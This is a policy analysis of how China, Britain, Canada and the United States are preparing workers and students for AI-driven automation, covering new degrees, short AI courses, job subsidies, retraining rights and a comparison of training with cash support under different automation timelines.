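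Earlier rushes to open fashionable degrees have ended badly. According to a 2026 article in the University of Jinan's *高教资讯*, blind expansion led to a surplus of graduates in software engineering and statistics. The internet of things, which connects everyday devices to computer networks, was a fashionable subject in the 2010s. By spring 2025, 20 universities had closed their degrees in it, while 34 others were opening theirs.

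The newest degrees face the same risk. In April 2026 the ministry let nine universities teach embodied intelligence, which puts AI into robots and other machines. Zou (2026), in *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields*, reports that Harbin Institute of Technology planned to admit 50 to 60 students that September. They will graduate in 2030, three years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers. The degree may prepare them for work that AI is already doing if that forecast is right, though they may be the people employers want if progress is slower.

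In its defence, the ministry says it now monitors the supply of graduates as well as demand for them. *Universities adjust majors for strategy* (Zou, 2025) reports that provinces have published lists of shortage and oversupplied degrees covering 473 subjects, and that a plan for 2025 to 2027 includes a national database to match graduates with jobs. Better data would help with ordinary surpluses, such as too many statisticians, but less with the effects of AI, because job vacancies in 2026 are weak evidence about demand in 2030. Small first intakes are a better safeguard, since a university can stop admissions at 60 students if the forecast is wrong.

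Chinese universities also teach new skills without creating new degrees. A "micro-major" is a set of three to eight courses that students take in the evenings, at weekends or in the holidays, alongside their main subject. Xinhua's *As AI reshapes jobs, China's universities race to patch up traditional majors* (2026) reports that 1,433 universities offered nearly 10,000 of them to about 300,000 students by May 2026. At China Agricultural University, students of accounting and veterinary medicine can take one in AI. If the micro-major goes out of date, the university can replace a few courses, and the students still have degrees in their main subjects.

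## National AI skills strategies and the proposals that go further

Chinese universities add AI to a degree through a few evening or weekend courses. Britain, Canada and the United States are trying something similar with working adults, often in much shorter courses, and are also paying companies to adopt AI. Their plans date from April 2025 to November 2026. Some targets run to 2034, but no plan gives a date by which its government expects AI to do most office work.

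### Britain aims for ten million workers

In June 2025 the UK government promised essential AI skills for 7.5 million workers by 2030 (*PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*). In January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* describes free online courses, written by companies and open to every adult. The courses, the shortest of which take under 20 minutes, teach people to use AI for tasks such as drafting text and paperwork. People who finish get a virtual badge.

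The programme had delivered a million courses by late January and more than 1.7 million by 8 June, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. At that rate, about 160,000 a month, the total would pass 10 million by the end of 2030. But the target is for 10 million workers, and someone who takes three courses adds three to the total. Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, points out that the total also measures completions rather than results.

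| Announced | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | £187 million | Digital and AI skills in classrooms and communities |
| 8 June 2026 | Over £200 million | AI adoption and skills, including £100 million to match British companies with British AI |
| 25 August 2026 | Over £400,000 | AI Career Launchpad in Barnsley |
| 24 October 2026 | £10 million a year | Research on how AI will change jobs |
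| 3 November 2026 | Over £800,000 | Four training projects in Barnsley |

The October plan came from a new chancellor, John Healey. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reports a total of more than £600 million. Most of the money is for security, with £415 million for protection against biological and cyber threats and for testing AI systems (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

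Ministers are testing longer training in Barnsley, a former mining town in the north of England. The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) describes the Launchpad, which offers six months of training and paid work placements. A separate pilot helps jobseekers use AI to write CVs and practise for interviews. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) describes the November projects. One will teach 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork, and another will train 100 residents, including women returning to work.

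Ministers say successful projects could become a national blueprint. If the first Launchpad group ran from January to July 2027, and officials waited six months to see who had kept a job, a national version could start in 2028 at the earliest. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI may already be able to automate all white-collar work by then.

### Canada counts the jobs it expects to gain

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, published a national strategy on 4 June 2026. It costs over C$2 billion and mixes new measures with ones already announced, according to Aldane, in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), from the Government of Canada, sets these targets:

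| Target | Date |
|---|---|
| AI courses for 1 million first-level college and university students, and training for over 3,000 teachers | None given |
| Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people | 2031 |
| Up to 250,000 new jobs from the adoption of AI | 2031 |
| 60% of businesses using AI, up from 12% | 2034 |

Canada's federal government relies on courses and placements partly because the provinces run the country's schools and universities. In September it launched the AI literacy programme with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. HCAMag's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* reports that workers and jobseekers can take a dedicated stream through the government's Job Bank.

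The strategy puts far more money into adoption than into training. It provides C$500 million in financing for small companies that want AI tools and another C$500 million for regional adoption programmes. In its skills chapter, the training and job-search measures with stated budgets are C$30 million for children's digital lessons and C$50 million to modernise the Job Bank. Even with this funding, the target of 60% adoption by 2034 is ambitious. Reaching it would take an increase of nearly 6 percentage points a year, while surveyed businesses expected to raise their use of AI by 2.5 points in the year to mid-2026.

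Canada's government used OECD modelling to estimate job gains but did not forecast losses. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said displacement was too difficult to predict, according to HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*. Losses are no harder to model than gains, since both depend on how employers use AI. If AI creates 250,000 jobs, Canada gains 50,000 overall if AI also removes 200,000, but loses 150,000 if it removes 400,000. The government would meet its job target in both cases.

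### The American plan relies on existing money

President Trump signed an order on AI education on 23 April 2025. It created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and directed departments to steer existing grants towards teacher training and AI-related apprenticeships. *America's AI Action Plan* followed in July. It directed departments to prioritise AI skills in existing education and workforce programmes, and proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work.

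In August the departments of Labor, Commerce and Education published *America's Talent Strategy*, which builds on a presidential target of a million new active apprentices. Many apprentices would train for trades such as electrical work, which data centres need and AI can't yet do. None of the three documents could provide new money, because only Congress can do that. Congress separately funded short courses through Workforce Pell grants.

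The action plan deals with displacement more directly than the Canadian strategy. It directs the Department of Labor to use "available discretionary funding, where appropriate" to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. It also calls for states to use their funds for responding to mass layoffs to train workers before they are dismissed. But the amount of help depends on what is left in budgets set for other purposes, and the main programme for workers displaced by trade has not accepted new entrants since 2022.

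### The same four questions for each plan

| | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI timeline does it assume? | None stated | None stated; business use of AI rises to 60% by 2034 | None stated; AI is "complementing their work—not replacing it" |
| Does it name a signpost and a trigger? | Research on jobs; no trigger | Official statistics on AI's effects; no trigger | Labour market research; no trigger |
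| Is there a review date? | No | A promise to "review and update", with no date | No |
| How long do the measures take? | Under 20 minutes to six months | Short courses; placements until 2031 | Short retraining; apprenticeships of up to about four years |

The national strategies fit gradual automation best. A target of teaching people to draft text with AI by 2030 makes sense only if employers will still want people to do that then. The Canadian Press's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) calls Canada's strategy "light on timelines and details".

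Britain has done the most to prepare for more than one AI future. In 2023, its Government Office for Science drew up five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaces them and reports that departments have used the earlier set to test policies. The new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department, will also study AI's effects under several scenarios. Its prospectus promises models that support "robust and resilient policy decisions under uncertainty". A separate unit is meant to advise ministers on when they need new policies.

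The UK government has not linked its research on AI and jobs to its training courses. Ministers raised the training target to 10 million on the same day that they published the *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which found that the evidence "does not yet provide clear answers" to many important policy questions. They could also have committed that day to reviewing the courses if, for example, the number of people under 25 starting office jobs fell by 15% in a year.

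The American action plan also calls for "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels", so it allows that AI might do more than complement workers. But it doesn't tie any spending to the results of that planning.

### If entry-level jobs disappear quickly

Canada's strategy mentions "entry-level roles shrinking" as a barrier, which Canada plans to address mostly through placements and retraining. The British government launched a partnership with industry on early careers in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Partnership to ensure entry-level jobs for young people* (2026). The government also has a £2.5 billion package of employment support for young people. The United States relies on apprenticeships.

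Subsidised placements work better when AI replaces only part of a junior's work. Suppose a company pays a junior €30,000 a year for work worth €32,000. If AI can do some of the same tasks cheaply and the junior's work falls in value to €22,000, a subsidy of €8,000 keeps the job open. If it falls to €5,000, the subsidy has to be €25,000, and the government is paying most of the wage.

Such a subsidy may still be worthwhile if companies will need experienced staff later. Mike Clancy, who leads the British union Prospect, warned in January that cutting graduate jobs now could leave the country short of higher-level skills. As with the sector programmes, companies may train too few people because competitors can hire them away, which is a good argument for public money unless AI is about to do the senior work too.

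### What a short AI course can achieve

Most of these measures teach people to use today's AI tools, and fewer prepare them for a change of occupation. Training in current tools is inexpensive and helps immediately. Only 21% of British workers say they feel confident using AI at work, and only 24% of Canadians report having had any AI training.

There is little evidence on the results of national AI skills strategies. Google, which sells AI tools, reported in 2025 that a few hours of training in British pilots persuaded many more people to use AI. Among women over 55 from poorer backgrounds, weekly use rose from 17% to 56% in three months. AI use was already rising that year, so the training probably caused only part of the increase. The pilots measured use, not pay or job security. In Singapore, short modules on all kinds of subjects raised wages by 0.8%.

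One experiment suggests that a short course can also make people too trusting. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some management consultants an AI model, others the model and brief training in how to use it, and the rest neither. On tasks the model could do well, both groups with AI produced much better work than the group without it, and the trained group did slightly better than the untrained one. On a problem designed to mislead the model, about 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and training. Each group had little more than 100 people, so the gap between the two AI groups may be chance, and AI has improved greatly since then. The experiment is still a good reason for courses to teach people to check AI's work.

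Teaching everyone in an occupation to use AI doesn't by itself protect the occupation. Suppose ten clerks each write 40 letters a day, and AI lets each write 60. If the firm still needs 400 letters a day, it needs only seven clerks. The first clerks to take a course are more likely to keep their jobs, but once all ten have taken it, three still lose their jobs, as in the queue the American automation commission described. The course saves jobs only if cheaper letters bring in enough new business.

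Preparing workers for a different occupation costs more. A clerk who wants to become an electrician needs several years of training and an income while training. Of the measures in the three plans, American apprenticeships come closest to providing both, and the Barnsley Launchpad offers a six-month version for jobs that involve AI. Canada has promised to assess its training for mid-career workers and to create alliances of employers, unions and colleges in six sectors.

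### Four kinds of response

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that training is too narrow a response. It points out that retraining doesn't create good jobs by itself, and that the United States spends less on training as a share of its economy than other rich countries and gets poor results. It sorts the alternatives into four groups:

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
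|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without stopping the use of AI | Illinois's 2025 ban on replacing community college teachers with AI; laws requiring a human decision on health insurance claims |
| Steers | Encourage employers to use AI to help workers, and workers to choose less exposed jobs | Government purchasing rules; tax changes; recruitment into nursing and building trades |
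| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Better unemployment insurance; wage insurance; retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work | A shorter working week; a public fund that owns shares in AI companies; income or job guarantees |

Laws that slow automation matter most for training that takes a long time. In the fast scenario for accounting, nearly all the work disappears within three years of the first job losses, while a ministry needs six years to produce graduates of a different degree. A law that spread the losses over six years would let the first of those graduates arrive in time. The ministry would also need to use the extra years to train students differently, because delaying the losses does not by itself leave students better prepared.

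When a law keeps AI from providing a service, customers pay more or wait longer for it. Existing workers also gain an interest in keeping the law after it has served its purpose. An expiry date would help with that, though Trade Adjustment Assistance shows that it can end a programme whether or not people still need it. The state laws so far cover only a few occupations, and many aim to protect patients and consumers more than jobs.

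Steering workers toward particular occupations requires a forecast of which jobs will be automated. Brookings recommends nursing and the building trades because they have chronic shortages and are less vulnerable to automation, but it doesn't call them "future-proof". A government that guesses wrong about robots could send thousands of people into trades just as wages in those trades fall.

Policies that steer how employers use AI depend less on predicting which occupations will last. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want tax changes and government purchasing to favour AI that makes workers more valuable. Johnson now chairs Britain's AI Economics Institute, whose research questions include what makes AI "pro-worker". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, charities and universities, published voluntary guidelines for the same purpose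 in 2023. Under these guidelines, developers and employers assess how an AI system will affect the number and quality of jobs before they use it. However, companies that plan large job cuts have little reason to follow voluntary guidelines. Officials would also struggle to tell which AI helps workers, because software that lets one accountant do the work of two helps that accountant but harms the other.

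Brookings also found that AI companies have joined the debate. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework organised around scenarios for AI's effect on the economy. It includes wage insurance and an investment account for every American. OpenAI has described a public wealth fund. Both companies would benefit if voters worried less about AI, so their support is weak evidence that these policies are affordable or would work.

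### A right to retraining

New Jersey legislators have introduced several bills to create a "right to retraining", and Brookings considers the state a leader on the idea. The Workers' Right to Training Act, a 2019 federal bill that Congress didn't pass, would have required employers to train staff when new technology changed their jobs.

A right of this kind makes the company that gains from automation pay some of the cost. It also slows automation slightly by making it more expensive to replace staff. Training starts while people still have a wage, which avoids the worst problem of the American programmes.

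A right to employer-paid retraining would do little for young people. Lichtinger and Hosseini found that companies using AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people, and a graduate who was never hired has no employer to claim against. The right could even reduce hiring further, because each new employee would add to a firm's future training costs. Small firms could also struggle to pay. Workers might have to prove that AI had changed their jobs, which would be hard because, as Brookings warns, all current measures of AI's effect on jobs are indirect.

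### Training or income first

People who expect fast automation see little point in training for jobs that may vanish before the course ends. They want money for displaced workers now, or a guaranteed income for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote this year about disruption to "most existing jobs" within a few years, but he only sketched how governments should respond. If he is right, even a good course prepares people for a shrinking number of vacancies.

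Those who expect gradual change reply that work will move between occupations, as it has before, and that people who receive only income support may lose their skills and contacts while they wait. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* similarly argues that uneven effects call for targeted, adaptable workforce policy more than sweeping intervention. The strongest evidence for training comes from the American programmes that each focus on one industry.

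Timelines are only part of the disagreement, as an invented example shows. A government can give a displaced clerk either a €10,000 course or €10,000 in cash. If automation is slow, the course adds €4,000 a year to the clerk's pay for ten years, €40,000 in total. If automation is fast, the occupation the course trains for disappears too, and the course adds nothing. If the probability of fast automation is *p*, the expected value of the course is €40,000 × (1 − *p*), ignoring interest.

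| How the government values cash for someone without a job | Value of the €10,000 | The course is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| The same as later earnings | €10,000 | 75% |
| Twice as much as later earnings | €20,000 | 50% |

In the second row, someone who used Erdil's 20% as a rough stand-in for *p* would choose the course, and someone who used Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50% would choose the cash. In the first row, both might choose the course. People can therefore agree on policy despite disagreeing about AI. Those who share a view of AI can still differ on how much it matters to help people immediately.

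The quality of the course can matter more than either. If a course adds only €1,000 a year to earnings, it is worth at most €10,000 even if automation is certain to be slow, so cash is at least as good however likely fast automation is. The American training vouchers had no measurable effect on earnings, which makes them a poor choice on any timeline.

Cash payments are also hard to scale. Paying £10,000 a year to a million displaced workers would cost Britain £10 billion a year, 50 times the June package. The government would owe that much only if a million people lost their jobs, so the promise would cost little if automation were slow. Paying the same amount to all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £550 billion a year, however fast automation moved. Targeted support is much easier to defend while experts disagree about that speed, though it misses people who were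 never employed.

### What both sides could accept

Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about how fast workers will be displaced does not justify delaying help. Several measures make sense whether displacement is fast or slow.

Governments could pay people a living allowance while they train, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did and Singapore does now. People who expect fast automation can regard the allowance as income support, and those who expect slow automation can regard it as part of the cost of the course. Brookings points to Denmark, which combines fairly easy hiring and dismissal with generous benefits and active help finding work.

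Benefits could also rise automatically with unemployment, as they would under the bill Senate Democrats introduced in October. But job losses among young people barely change the overall rate, so they might not trigger an increase. Suppose people under 25 are an eighth of the workforce, their unemployment rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and everyone else's stays at 4%. The national rate rises from 4.75% to 6%, well below the bill's 8.5% threshold. A separate trigger based on youth unemployment would respond to these losses, and the benefit would have to cover people with no work history, whom American unemployment insurance usually excludes.

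Training for occupations that are short of workers now, such as nursing, is a third candidate. A nurse who qualifies in 2030 may still find that AI has changed the job, but the shortage already exists, and the training will benefit patients if automation is slow. Someone who expects fast automation might accept courses of a year or two but object to longer ones.

Both sides also need better figures on hiring. More than 30 large companies have agreed to share information with the British government about how they use AI, but they volunteered and may not resemble other employers. The tax authority already receives monthly pay records for nearly every employee, and the government uses them to publish employment by age and industry, but the records don't include occupation. If employers had to add it, ministers could see within weeks whether companies had stopped hiring junior programmers or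 paralegals.
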